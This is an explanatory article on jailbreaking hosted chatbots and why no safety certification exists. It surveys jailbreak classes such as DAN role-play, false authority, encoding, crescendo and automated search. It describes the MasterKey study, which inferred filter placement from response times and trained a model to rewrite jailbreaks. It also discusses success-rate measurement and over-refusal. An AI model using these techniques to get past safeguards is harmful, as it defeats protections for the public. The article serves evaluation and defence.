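# Jailbreaking closed-source chatbots such as ChatGPT, Bard and Bing Chat, and the missing safety certification

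## What a hosted chatbot is, what a jailbreak is, and what certification means

A hosted chatbot is a chat model whose weights stay on the company's own computers. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model behaves. Everyone else uses the model through an app or an API, an interface that lets other software send text and get text back. Examples include OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Anthropic's Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok. Microsoft renamed Bing Chat to Copilot in late 2023, and Google renamed Bard to Gemini in early 2024, so older studies use the earlier names.

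The company that runs a hosted chatbot (the provider) tries to stop it from giving harmful answers, such as instructions for a weapon or working malware. Any measure that serves this purpose is a safeguard, including safety training, filters on input and output, monitoring and account suspension. A jailbreak is one or more inputs that get the chatbot to give an answer the safeguards are meant to prevent. Users have shared jailbreaks for ChatGPT on social media since it was first released, and providers have kept training and patching their chatbots against them. As of December 2026, nobody issues a certificate that a chatbot withstands jailbreaks. A hospital or school that wants to know whether one does has to rely on test scores, company documents and occasional outside inspections. How useful this evidence is depends on how the services work and what the tests count.

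### One message, from the keyboard to the reply

A chatbot service puts its own standing instructions, called the system prompt, before the user's question. The system prompt describes the chatbot's task and manner. Users normally do not see it, although Anthropic publishes its system prompts. The language model receives the system prompt and the user's words as one continuous text. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces many weaknesses of such systems to the lack of a separate channel for instructions, which means that something the user types can override what the developer wrote.

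A filter may then check the question. This is usually a classifier, a smaller AI system that sorts text into acceptable and suspect. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, describes two stages. A fast classifier checks whether the conversation touches biology, chemistry or cybersecurity and passes anything it flags to a second model, which compares the content with a list of threats and decides whether to block it. If a question is stopped, the user may see a refusal or an answer from a different model. Anthropic explains that when a biology request to Claude Fable 5 trips the classifier, Opus 5, a model with less biological capability, answers instead.

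If nothing has stopped the question, the model writes a reply. Safety training has taught it to decline some requests, and a refusal is ordinary text like any other answer. Which requests it declines can depend on the account, so two people can send the same words and get different replies. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a stricter setting for accounts the company considers higher-risk, under which the model refuses a wider range of cybersecurity requests.

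An output filter checks the reply as it appears. For higher-risk uses, OpenAI monitors the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it works). When a pattern looks suspicious, the reply pauses on the user's screen while a separate check examines the content, then resumes or ends. Claude can also stop partway through a reply, and Anthropic's developer page *Refusals and fallback* advises developers to discard the partial text.

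Account enforcement comes last, and users may not notice it for some time. Monitoring systems flag suspicious accounts for automated and sometimes human review, after which OpenAI may restrict, suspend or ban them. Anthropic charges for some refusals, partly to make it harder to try to get around its safeguards on a large scale. These measures also affect people who mean no harm. In *MASTERKEY*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023) left the Chinese chatbot Ernie out of a first round of tests, partly because it suspended accounts after repeated failed jailbreaks.

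Refusals can come from several places but usually look the same. Deng and colleagues complained that they could learn almost nothing about a chatbot's defences from a stock sentence such as "I cannot help with that". Developers can now learn a little more, at least from Anthropic. According to *Handle streaming refusals*, Anthropic's API marks a classifier's refusal with a special code, reports a failed input check as an error, and delivers the model's own refusal as plain text. It does not show where a classifier's threshold lies. OpenAI gave the outside testers it chose for GPT-6 Astra feedback on which stage had blocked them, and described this as going beyond what ordinary product access allows.

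An outsider with black-box access, who can only send inputs and read outputs, tests all of a chatbot's safety layers at once and cannot tell which of them blocked an attack. If one filter blocked all the attacks, a small change to that filter could undo the test result. OpenAI's main jailbreak evaluations have the opposite limitation. They test the model with its production filters switched off, so they measure only one layer.

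### The main classes of jailbreak

NIST classifies jailbreaking as a direct prompting attack, in which the attacker is the person using the chatbot. Hiding instructions in a web page for a chatbot to read is a separate problem, called indirect prompt injection.

The classes are easier to see with a harmless example, a hypothetical bookshop chatbot whose only rule is never to give away the ending of a detective novel.

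In role-play framing, the user asks the chatbot to play a character, in this example perhaps the murderer recalling the crime in old age. The best-known real case is "Do Anything Now" (DAN), a character supposedly free of all rules. GAO's *Malicious Use of Generative AI* (2025), a briefing from the US Congress's audit office, notes that developers have since programmed systems to stop DAN, but that role-play can still succeed, especially when combined with other techniques.

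A user who invokes false authority claims a position or purpose that would make the request legitimate. In the bookshop example, the user might claim to be the novel's editor, who needs to check the last chapter. Claiming that the question is "for research" is another example.

Encoding changes the form of a question but not its meaning, as when a user asks it in Morse code. Ciphers, odd spellings and translation into a rarely used language do the same.

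Gradual escalation spreads the request over a conversation. The user asks who had a key to the library, then who lied about the train, and after six polite questions has learned the name without asking for it. GAO calls this "crescendo".

In automated search, a program repeatedly rewords the question and keeps the versions that bring the chatbot closer to answering. The program is often a language model, with a second one judging the results.

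An attack can belong to several of these classes at once, and finer divisions exist, such as the taxonomy in FAR.AI's July 2026 work. For testing, the distinction between static and adaptive attacks matters at least as much. A static attack is fixed in advance, while in an adaptive attack the attacker revises the attempt in response to the chatbot's replies. Automated search and gradual escalation are usually adaptive. A chatbot that has learned to refuse every jailbreak on a known list may still be vulnerable to an attacker who keeps adjusting. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works on most harmful requests in a domain, so the attacker doesn't have to develop a new one for each request.

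An attacker who has a model's weights can calculate which changes to an input will push the output in the wanted direction. Outsiders don't have a hosted chatbot's weights, so they usually develop the attack on a stand-in model and hope it also works on the chatbot, according to *Survey of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models Revealed by Adversarial Attacks* (Shayegani, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2023).

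### Why jailbreaks work

The standard explanation comes from Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, and has two parts.

They call one of them competing objectives. A chatbot's training rewards it for continuing text plausibly, following instructions, and declining harmful requests. Most of the time these goals are compatible. A jailbreak can make them conflict, so that the chatbot can decline only by ignoring a harmless-looking instruction or breaking off a text that would plainly continue. The pressure to be helpful may then outweigh the pressure to be safe. Role-play exploits this conflict, and so does claiming a research purpose, which *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) gives as an example.

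The other part is mismatched generalization. A model learns language from an enormous and varied body of text, but the safety training that teaches it to refuse uses a much smaller one, so it can understand inputs that the safety training never covered. The bookshop's chatbot understands Morse code because the internet contains Morse code, but if nobody trained it to keep the secret when asked in Morse code, it may answer.

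Wei and colleagues tested the explanation by using it to build attacks, which they tried on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. The attacks succeeded on more than 96% of the requests they evaluated, including all 32 taken or adapted from the companies' own red-teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its failures). As a control, they reversed the instructions in one attack that relied on competing objectives. GPT-4 then gave no forbidden answer to any request in the set, which suggests that the original attack worked because of the conflict between goals and not just its unusual wording. They counted any on-topic answer as a success, without checking whether it was correct.

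They argued from this that bigger models would not solve the problem, because the conflict comes from what training rewards, and a more capable model understands more kinds of input that safety training has to cover. Safeguards would need to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect.

It is still unclear how much this explanation accounts for. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) treats it as a prominent hypothesis and says that the reasons safeguards fail under particular attacks are not well enough understood. OpenAI's recent results are compatible with the hypothesis. The company trained GPT-6 Astra against automated attackers and found that it also resisted attackers not used in training much better than its predecessors did. If narrow safety training was part of the problem, broader safety training should have this effect.

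### What an attack success rate measures

Researchers usually report jailbreak test results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts judged to have produced the forbidden answer. Many studies instead measure the share of requests, and count a request as a success if any one of its attempts works.

The measured success rate of a jailbreak can change even when the chatbot doesn't, as an invented example from the bookshop shows. A tester picks 20 novels, asks once about each with the same jailbreak, and has someone who has read the books check the replies. The chatbot reveals two endings, a rate of 10%. The tester could then replace ten of the novels with classics whose endings the shop never wanted kept secret. If the chatbot discusses all ten and gives away the ending of one of the other novels, the rate is 11 out of 20, or 55%. The tester could instead keep the original novels, ask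 about each one ten times, and count a novel as spoiled if any reply gave the ending. If every try has a 10% chance of success, independent of the others, the chance of at least one success per novel is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Or the tester could keep the original test but replace the human reader with a program that counts any reply without an apology as a success. Eight of the failed replies had offered a vague or invented ending, so the rate would become 10 out of 20, or 50%.

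All of these effects occur in real studies. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) re-examined a published set of 160 "harmful" requests and found some that violate no provider's policy under any reasonable reading, such as a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests under political activities, they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline, and two clearly allowed.

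Selection can also skew results in subtler ways. On one set of biology jailbreaks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% and GPT-6 Astra refused 97.3%. OpenAI had automated attackers write those prompts specifically to break earlier models, which largely explains the older model's low figure, as the company points out. The gap probably reflects real improvement, since half of the prompts came from an attacker that wasn't used in Astra's training, but 5.8% doesn't measure how often the older model refuses in daily use.

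An attack's measured success rate can depend more on the number of tries than on anything else. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a comparison in which one attack scored 89% with 392 responses per request to choose from, while a rival scored 31% with only one. They then gave a small version of Meta's Llama 2 model plain harmful requests, with no jailbreak, 50 times each, at a setting that makes its replies vary widely. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the general formula. If each try has a chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in K independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K, so 1% per try becomes about 60% after 90 tries. The rate after many tries is the relevant one for an attacker who can keep asking. In its tests with adaptive attackers, OpenAI accounts for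 repeated tries by giving the model credit only if it avoids unsafe help in all n attempts.

The judge makes the largest difference in the study by Nguyen and colleagues, who translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and tried them on three small open-weight models. The success rate was 96.0% according to a judge that only looked for refusal phrases, but 2.7% according to a language model that scored how specific and convincing each answer was. Disagreement alone does not prove either judge wrong, but the researchers read the final replies from one of the models and found that 31 of 50 had merely translated the request back into English. Even a judge that is usually right can mislead. Chouldechova and colleagues construct a case in which jailbreaks succeed half the time on each of two systems. A judge that is right on 80% of the replies from each system still reports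 success rates of 46% for one and 60% for the other, because its errors lower the first rate and raise the second.

### Scores, audits, proofs and certificates

People easily mix up different kinds of statement about a chatbot's safety. A benchmark score is the result of a fixed test on a particular version, for instance that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of one collection of cybersecurity jailbreaks. The score does not guarantee that the chatbot will refuse an attack outside the collection. A third-party audit is an independent body's check of a provider's claims, systems and practices. It may cover logs, staff procedures and incident records as well as the chatbot's answers, but people disagree about how much non-public material an auditor needs to see.

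A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a defence holds against every attack in a defined set, not an approval issued by an authority. For the bookshop, it might show that a question the filter catches will still be caught after an attacker adds up to twenty words. Within that set, the proof is stronger than any test could be, but it does not cover an attacker who adds twenty-one words or switches to Morse code.

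Certification is a qualified third party's formal statement that a product meets a written standard. It can draw on scores, audits and proofs, but it also needs a written requirement, a test method, a qualified independent tester, and a rule for when the certificate lapses.

The written requirement cannot be that no jailbreak works. GAO reports that NIST and others have found that no AI system can be fully secured. OpenAI considers it likely that some universal jailbreaks exist for any model of this type, and says it aims to make them take considerable time and effort to find. A usable requirement would therefore have to specify how much effort a jailbreak must take, for which harms, and how severe a failure must be to count. There is no common scale for severity yet. When Anthropic published a draft scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks in 2026, it wrote that no agreed framework for their severity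 existed, and in September of that year OpenAI was working with other companies on a shared rating system.

The test method would have to specify the requests, the number of tries, the attacker's access, and who or what judges the responses. It should also measure over-refusal (blocking harmless requests), since a chatbot that refuses everything passes every jailbreak test. OpenAI warns that some of the good scores of its smaller model GPT-6 Luna may reflect a general tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones.

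A tester can be skilled without being independent. Four private red-teaming firms examined GPT-6 Astra's safeguards and found no jailbreak that met the severity criteria. They knew the system well from long-standing relationships with OpenAI. But OpenAI selected them, and the test measured success against OpenAI's policies. A certifier would work to a standard that the provider does not control.

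The rule for when a certificate lapses is the part least familiar from ordinary product certification. A toaster on the shelf stays as the laboratory tested it, but a chatbot provider can retrain the model, change a filter's threshold or rewrite the system prompt overnight and keep the same product name. Anthropic says its classifiers may change in response to feedback. A certificate for such a service would have to identify the version of every layer it covers and list the changes that end it. It would also need a rule for when somebody publishes a new jailbreak and the service itself hasn't changed.

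## The 2023 tests of ChatGPT, Bard and Bing Chat

Early jailbreak studies looked mainly at ChatGPT. MasterKey, a study by Deng and colleagues at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and three other universities, compared ChatGPT with Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing Chat. The team had only black-box access, so they had to infer the safeguards from the chatbots' replies and response times. The chatbots they tested no longer exist in that form, and the success rates are out of date. The study is still worth examining in detail because Bard and Bing Chat looked almost immune to jailbreaks in one experiment and no better than GPT-4 in another.

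### Written rules and enforced rules

The team began with the usage policies for ChatGPT, Bard, Bing Chat and Baidu's Ernie, which state what customers may not do with the chatbots. They sorted the rules into ten categories, wrote five questions for each, and put the questions to the chatbots without a jailbreak. If a chatbot answered, they recorded the rule as not enforced.

| Service | Categories stated and enforced | Stated but not enforced | Enforced but not stated |
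|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Bard | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Bing Chat | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Ernie | 8 | 0 | 1 |

All four providers had and enforced rules against illegal activity, harmful or abusive content, adult content, and violations of privacy and other rights. Outside those categories, the chatbots' behaviour matched the policies poorly. Bing Chat answered questions about misleading and inappropriate content, both of which Microsoft's terms prohibited. Ernie refused questions about political campaigning, although Deng and colleagues found no rule against it in Baidu's policy. ChatGPT answered such questions even though OpenAI's policy prohibited political campaigning and lobbying.

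The campaigning result is weaker evidence than it looks. The paper prints only one of the five questions, which asks how to win over swing voters in a close election, and a politics student might ask the same thing. OpenAI was more worried about volume. A post on its developer forum, *Clarification regarding political/electoral use of GPT products*, quotes Kim Malfacini, who helped write the company's rules, telling the New York Times that campaigns could use its tools and that "it's the scaled use that we are trying to disallow here". OpenAI's current guidance, *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, keeps this distinction. Users may brainstorm slogans or draft a speech that a person will deliver, but they may not produce campaign emails, texts or posts at scale, or automate outreach to voters. Under that definition, answering the swing-voter question isn't a failure of enforcement.

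Other tests came closer to what the rule prohibited. In about five minutes, the Mozilla Foundation used an ordinary ChatGPT Plus subscription to produce personalised campaign advertisements, which OpenAI's policy explicitly banned. Engadget's *ChatGPT is easily exploited for political messaging despite OpenAI's policies* reports that the Washington Post also got ChatGPT to break the March 2023 campaigning rules. So Deng and colleagues were probably right that the chatbot did not enforce the rule, even if questions like the one they printed could not have shown it.

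OpenAI did enforce the rule in ways that test questions would not reveal. According to Semafor's *OpenAI shut down DC company's pitch to apply ChatGPT to politics*, OpenAI stepped in after FiscalNote, a Washington firm, advertised that it would use ChatGPT in the lobbying industry, and the lines disappeared from FiscalNote's press release. Yen (2024) reported in *OpenAI Shuts Down ChatGPT Use in Bot Supporting Dean Phillips* that OpenAI cut off a bot supporting the presidential candidate in January 2024, its first move against a campaign use. Parks (2026) reported in *OpenAI starts election ‘war room’ to monitor products during midterm races* that the company ran a "war room" during the 2026 midterm elections to watch for violations of its terms. How well this enforcement works is hard to judge from outside. Slashdot's *How US Campaigns Are Already Using AI to Try to Sway Voters* (2026) cites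 a Washington Post count of 39 congressional candidates who reported paying for OpenAI subscriptions, but this breaks no rule because campaigns may use the tools for research and internal memos.

Certifying that a provider enforces its rules would therefore require a separate definition of enforcement for each rule. Five questions typed into a chat window can test a ban on a kind of content, but not a ban on a volume of use, which only the provider can see in its account records.

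### Eighty-five known jailbreaks

For the main experiments, the team kept the four categories that every provider prohibited, with five questions in each. They collected 85 known jailbreaks from a website and an earlier paper, and replaced mentions of ChatGPT with the name of the chatbot under test. They tried every jailbreak with every question ten times on ChatGPT running GPT-3.5, ChatGPT running GPT-4, Bard and Bing Chat, for a total of 68,000 attempts. They reviewed the replies by hand.

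The jailbreaks succeeded 21.12% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 7.13% on GPT-4, but only 0.63% on Bing Chat and 0.40% on Bard. Bing Chat gave 43 forbidden answers and Bard gave 27. No jailbreak on the list worked consistently on either.

The reported percentages do not match the test design. Each chatbot should have received 4,250 attempts per category (85 × 5 × 10), but the paper reports GPT-3.5's 400 successes on adult content as 23.53%, which implies 1,700 attempts. If 4,250 is correct, GPT-3.5's overall rate falls from 21% to about 8%, and the average for the four chatbots falls from 7.3% to 2.9%. The paper does not explain the discrepancy. It affects all four chatbots equally, so their ranking does not change, but it is a reason not to rely on the exact rates.

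Part of the gap between the chatbots comes from the list of jailbreaks. People had written most of them for ChatGPT and presumably shared the ones that worked there. Replacing "ChatGPT" with "Bard" does not adapt the rest of the wording to Bard's different model. Bard moved to Google's own PaLM 2 on 10 May 2023, according to Android Authority's *Google Bard gains a huge upgrade thanks to PaLM 2* (2023).

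Bing Chat is harder to explain this way, because it also ran on GPT-4, as Microsoft confirmed in March 2023 (Morris, 2023, *Microsoft opens its Bing chatbot to basically everyone*). The same jailbreaks worked about eleven times as often on GPT-4 in ChatGPT as on GPT-4 in Bing Chat. Much of the difference presumably came from what Microsoft had put around the model. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) lists standing instructions, web search results added to the model's input, classifiers, and a cap on the number of turns in a conversation. The comparison isn't clean, because Microsoft had spent months adapting GPT-4 for search and the two companies may have been running different versions. But it suggests that a jailbreak score for a model may not hold for every product built on it.

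The comparison between OpenAI's two models is clearer. The known jailbreaks worked 66% less often on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5. OpenAI had announced that, in its internal evaluations, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. The outside test used different requests but also found an improvement.

The chatbots also responded differently to failed jailbreak attempts. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 named the policy that the request violated, and elaborated when the researchers asked. Bard and Bing Chat only said that they could not help, and gave no explanation when the researchers asked which rule they had broken.

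### What response times could reveal

Deng and colleagues suspected that Bard and Bing Chat had filters outside the model. The wording of the refusals didn't show whether this was true, so they measured how long the refusals took. A language model writes its reply one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, so longer replies take longer. If a refusal takes ten seconds to arrive, the model may have spent that time writing a reply that a filter then discarded. The idea comes from an old attack on websites, in which the attacker makes a database pause whenever a guess is correct, so that a delay confirms the guess.

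The researchers first had to check that longer answers take longer to generate. They asked each chatbot for answers of 50, 100, 150 and 200 tokens. Bard's average time rose from 3.3 to 8.5 seconds and Bing Chat's from 10.1 to 18.5. The correlation between length and time was 0.84 for GPT-4, 0.76 for Bard, 0.57 for GPT-3.5 and 0.47 for Bing Chat. The researchers call all four correlations strong, but this overstates Bing Chat's, where length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in time. Bing Chat searched the web before it answered, which probably added delays unrelated to the length of the reply.

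To run the test on the bookshop's chatbot, a customer sends one message with two requests, first for a 200-word description of the crime shelf and then for the ending of a novel. If a filter checks messages before they reach the model, the refusal comes almost at once. If the filter checks only replies, the refusal comes after the model has finished describing the shelf. The customer then reverses the order of the requests. If the filter checks only the complete reply, the refusal takes as long as before. If it checks the reply while the model is writing, it stops the model near the beginning.

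Refusals took about as long as full harmless answers when the forbidden request came last. At 200 tokens, refusals averaged 10.1 seconds on Bard and 21.6 on Bing Chat, compared with 10.5 and 20.2 for harmless answers. Refusals averaged 1.3 seconds on Bard and 4.9 on Bing Chat when the forbidden request came first. The team concluded that neither service filtered input and that both checked the reply while generating it. The team also asked for answers with a forbidden word at a chosen position. Refusals arrived at roughly the time the model would have reached that word, so the team inferred that the filters matched keywords.

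The drop in the reversed test is far too large to be noise, but it may not come from a filter. Even without one, a model would finish early if its training led it to refuse the first request and stop writing. Timing alone is not enough to distinguish these two causes.

The conclusion about input filters was probably wrong, at least for Bing Chat. In April 2023 Microsoft wrote that its classifiers flagged harmful content in "search queries, chat prompts, or generated responses", and that it had designed additional prompt classifiers for features such as chat. A later version of the document, published after Microsoft renamed the service Copilot, still mentions classifiers for content that users submit. Deng and colleagues had assumed that a service would stop as soon as it detected a forbidden request, to avoid wasting computing power. They acknowledged that the test would fail on a service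 that kept writing. Microsoft could respond to a flag by steering the user to another topic or to ordinary search, which might not look like an instant refusal. The classifiers may instead have missed these particular questions. The study recommended that providers add input filtering, although Microsoft had said that it already used it.

The statistics behind the keyword inference are flawed. The team compared observed with predicted times at four lengths on two services, which gave eight p-values. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if only chance is at work.) They took the average, 0.07, to mean that the times matched. Averaging p-values is not a valid test, and a single value of 0.56 pulled the average up. The other seven comparisons showed significant differences at the usual 5% level. The times were still fairly close, for instance 22.1 seconds against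 a predicted 20.2 on Bing Chat, so a filter that reacts soon after a forbidden word appears is plausible. No experiment in the paper shows whether such a filter looks words up in a list or quickly judges their meaning.

The paper acknowledges some of this, using "likely" or "seem" in several findings and calling its picture of the defences an approximation. The researchers also built an attack based on these inferences, and it worked on both services. Its success is some evidence for the inferences, although an attack can succeed for reasons its designers didn't have in mind. A certifier with access to the provider's system design would not have to infer how the defences work.

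### Jailbreaks written by a trained model

The last experiment replaced the fixed list of attacks with prompts written by language models. The team trained Vicuna, an open model, to rewrite known jailbreaks, with a higher reward for versions that worked on more questions and more chatbots. The trained model, also called MasterKey, wrote ten versions of each of the 85 originals. For comparison, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Vicuna without this training rewrote the same prompts. The whole experiment used 272,000 queries. The table shows the percentage of successful queries, averaged over the four categories.

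| Target | Known jailbreaks | Rewritten by GPT-4 | Rewritten by MasterKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 21.1 | 32.7 | 43.7 |
| GPT-4 | 7.2 | 9.8 | 14.5 |
| Bard | 0.4 | 2.1 | 14.5 |
| Bing Chat | 0.6 | 1.5 | 13.6 |
| All four | 7.3 | 11.5 | 21.6 |

Overall, 21.58% of MasterKey's queries succeeded, compared with 7.33% for the existing jailbreaks. GPT-3.5 raised MasterKey's average considerably, and the average for the other three chatbots was about 14%. NTU Singapore (2023), the university's press office, announced that the prompts were three times more effective than those generated by language models, but they were 1.9 times as effective as GPT-4's rewrites, the strongest competition.

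MasterKey roughly doubled the success rate on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but raised it more than thirtyfold on Bard, to 14.51%, and more than twentyfold on Bing Chat, to 13.63%. The two services had resisted jailbreaks far better than GPT-4 in the first experiment, but that lead disappeared because their resistance was specific to the 85 prompts on the original list. A certificate based on the first experiment would have rated Bing Chat far above ChatGPT running on GPT-4, and the last experiment in the same paper would have contradicted that rating. When GPT-4 was used to reword the prompts, the gains on Bard and Bing Chat were smaller, which suggests that rewording alone was not enough and that training on prompts that had worked made most of the difference.

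### Counting queries and counting prompts

Deng and colleagues report two success rates that are easy to confuse. The query rate, 21.58%, is an ordinary attack success rate. The prompt rate, 26.05%, is the share of generated jailbreaks that succeeded at least once.

The 26.05% figure makes sense only as an average of separate rates for each chatbot. It cannot be the share of the 850 prompts that worked on at least one chatbot, because 43.7% of queries succeeded on GPT-3.5 alone. If every prompt gets the same number of tries, the share of prompts that work at least once cannot be lower than the share of queries that succeed, so at least 43.7% of the prompts must have worked on GPT-3.5.

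On that reading, the successes were concentrated in a minority of prompts. Each prompt was tried with 20 different questions. If every query had an independent 21.58% chance of success, more than 99% of the prompts would succeed at least once, but only about 26% did. The prompts that worked on a chatbot at all worked on roughly 83% of the questions there (21.58 divided by 26.05), and the rest failed on every question. The researchers likewise concluded that a handful of very effective prompts drove the results, especially on Bard and Bing Chat.

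The average success rate of 21.58% understates the risk, because an attacker who finds one of the effective prompts can reuse it for almost anything in these categories. Such a prompt is close to a universal jailbreak. A certifier would want to know the success rate of the best prompt as well as the average, since an attacker has no reason to keep using the ones that fail.

### What the rates leave out

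The team counted an attempt as successful if the chatbot tried to answer the forbidden question. They did not check whether the answer was correct, so the 14.51% for Bard measures how often it broke the rules, which could be well above how often it gave useful help. The paper also doesn't say whether people or software judged the replies to the 272,000 queries in the last experiment.

Success rates also depend on the choice of questions. MasterKey's success rate was highest in the privacy category on all four chatbots. The one privacy question in the paper's appendix asks how to monitor an employee's computer secretly, which is much milder than the sample question from the illegal category, about robbing a bank. If the other privacy questions were similar, the success rate may have been higher because the chatbots had less reason to refuse.

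Account suspension limited what the team could measure. They tried jailbreaks on Ernie only at the end, with 20 prompts and 20 questions translated into Chinese, because more attempts risked losing the account. The success rate was 6.45%. Suspension is quite a good defence against somebody who needs many tries, but a success rate per query doesn't measure its effect.

Nobody can repeat the measurements now. The researchers immediately reported successful attacks to the providers, who could then patch them, and withheld the generated prompts for safety reasons. Both decisions were responsible, but they make the numbers harder to check. The paper also gives no test dates and no version details beyond the model names, and Microsoft was changing Bing Chat daily during its preview period. Because providers can also change a model without announcing it, current success rates have to come from newer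 tests, such as FAR.AI's from July 2026. Bard was replaced before Deng and colleagues presented MasterKey at a conference that opened in San Diego on 26 February 2024. Willison's *Items tagged bard* links to a review of 8 February that describes Google's new Gemini Advanced as a rebranded Bard running on a different model, Gemini Ultra.

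## Changes behind an unchanged name: comparing ChatGPT across months

Nobody can repeat the MasterKey measurements, partly because the chatbots have changed since. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) measured how much the models behind ChatGPT changed between March and June 2023. OpenAI's API offered snapshots (saved versions) of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from both months, so the researchers could put the same questions to all four. They used eight tasks, including mathematics, programming, opinion surveys, a medical exam and questions a chatbot should refuse.

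Between March and June, GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The share of opinion questions GPT-4 answered fell from 97.6% to 22.1%, and the share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Its score on questions that required several Wikipedia searches rose from 1.2% to 37.8%. Scores on the medical exam and on visual puzzles changed by less than five percentage points.

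### Sensitive questions, with and without a jailbreak

For the safety task, Chen and colleagues wrote 100 questions that a chatbot is not supposed to answer directly. They asked each question plainly and then again inside AIM, a role-play jailbreak with the most votes in a large public collection. The table shows the percentage of questions each snapshot answered.

| Model | Plain, March | Plain, June | With jailbreak, March | With jailbreak, June |
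|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 21 | 5 | 78 | 31 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2 | 8 | 100 | 96 |

GPT-4 became much harder to jailbreak with this prompt. GPT-3.5's changes, six questions in one direction and four in the other, are small enough to be due to chance.

In March, GPT-3.5 looked safer than GPT-4 on the plain questions, but the jailbreak worked on GPT-3.5 every time. For anyone worried about deliberate misuse, a test without jailbreaks would have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

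The reason GPT-4 became safer is less clear. Chen and colleagues suggest that OpenAI probably added a stronger safety layer. But AIM was famous, and OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 against that prompt, so a less famous jailbreak might still have worked in June. The June snapshot also declined most of the opinion questions, which are harmless, so part of the improvement may have been a general tendency to refuse.

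### Changed behaviour and lost ability

Many readers took the study as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) argued in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that it showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. A model acquires its abilities in pre-training, which takes months and happens once per model. Companies regularly redo fine-tuning, the cheaper training that follows, and it largely determines which abilities the model displays.

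The programming result supports them. The June snapshots had started putting formatting marks around their code, and the automatic checker rejected anything that wasn't code. Chen and colleagues later stripped the extra text and found that GPT-4's score had risen from 52% in March to 70% in June.

The first version of the study tested whether GPT-4 could identify primes using only prime numbers, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and found that GPT-4 had gone from nearly always guessing "prime" to nearly always guessing "composite". Chen and colleagues then added composites to their test, and the March snapshot still got 84% right, far better than guessing. The results probably differ because Narayanan and Kapoor left out composites with a factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues chose theirs at random, so most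 would have had a small factor that made them easy to identify as composite. The June snapshot had also stopped showing its working, even when prompted to. This is also a change in behaviour, but it still matters to a user who needs the right answer.

The objection makes the problem worse for a safety test, because a refusal is a behaviour. A model that declines to explain how to make a weapon may still be able to explain it, since safety training only makes it less likely to do so. A jailbreak test therefore measures the part of a chatbot that is easiest to change and that providers change most often.

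A certifier also can't assume that every update makes a chatbot safer. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), two kinds of automated attack succeeded on 2.72% of attempts against Claude Fable 5 and 8.19% against the newer Fable 5.1.

### How an outsider can test for a change

Chen and colleagues knew which snapshot they were using because OpenAI had labelled each one. Without labels, an outsider has to judge from the replies whether the chatbot has changed. A single different reply doesn't show that it has, since a chatbot can answer the same question differently twice in a row. The outsider needs to know whether the replies differ more than they would if nothing had changed.

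Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test. The tester sends the same prompts, say 25 of them, to two endpoints (addresses where an API serves a model) and collects about ten replies per prompt from each. The next step is to score how similar two replies to the same prompt are, by counting the positions at which they have the same character or token. If S is the average similarity, the distance between endpoints A and B is

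S(A, A) + S(B, B) − 2 × S(A, B).

If A and B serve the same model, a reply from A resembles one from B as much as it resembles another from A, and the distance between the two sets of replies is close to zero. To find out how large that distance could get by chance, the tester can mix all the replies together, split them randomly into two groups, compute the distance again, and repeat this many times. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, the tester reports a difference only if the real distance is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones.

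In simulations with that false-alarm rate, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for watermarked models and quantized ones, which are stored with less numerical precision to save money. Gao and colleagues then audited 31 commercial endpoints that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, at a cost of less than a dollar each. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had published. One company's version of a small Llama model differed from Meta's original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

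Meta's weights are public, so there was an original to compare with. For a hosted chatbot, the tester can instead compare new replies with earlier ones from the same endpoint. *What the Middleman Delivers* (2026) notes that this kind of tracking can show that something changed, but not what the model originally was.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, looked for ways a provider could evade such tests. Mixing in replies from a quantized version worked well. When these made up 20% of the total, the test flagged the mixture about 5% of the time, which is the false-alarm rate. For smaller models, the detection rate stayed below 20% even without mixing, far below Gao and colleagues' median, so the test's power seems to depend a lot on the model. A provider could also recognise the test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. Asking the chatbot what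 it is also helps little, because models can rarely state their own size or precision correctly and a system prompt can make them give another name.

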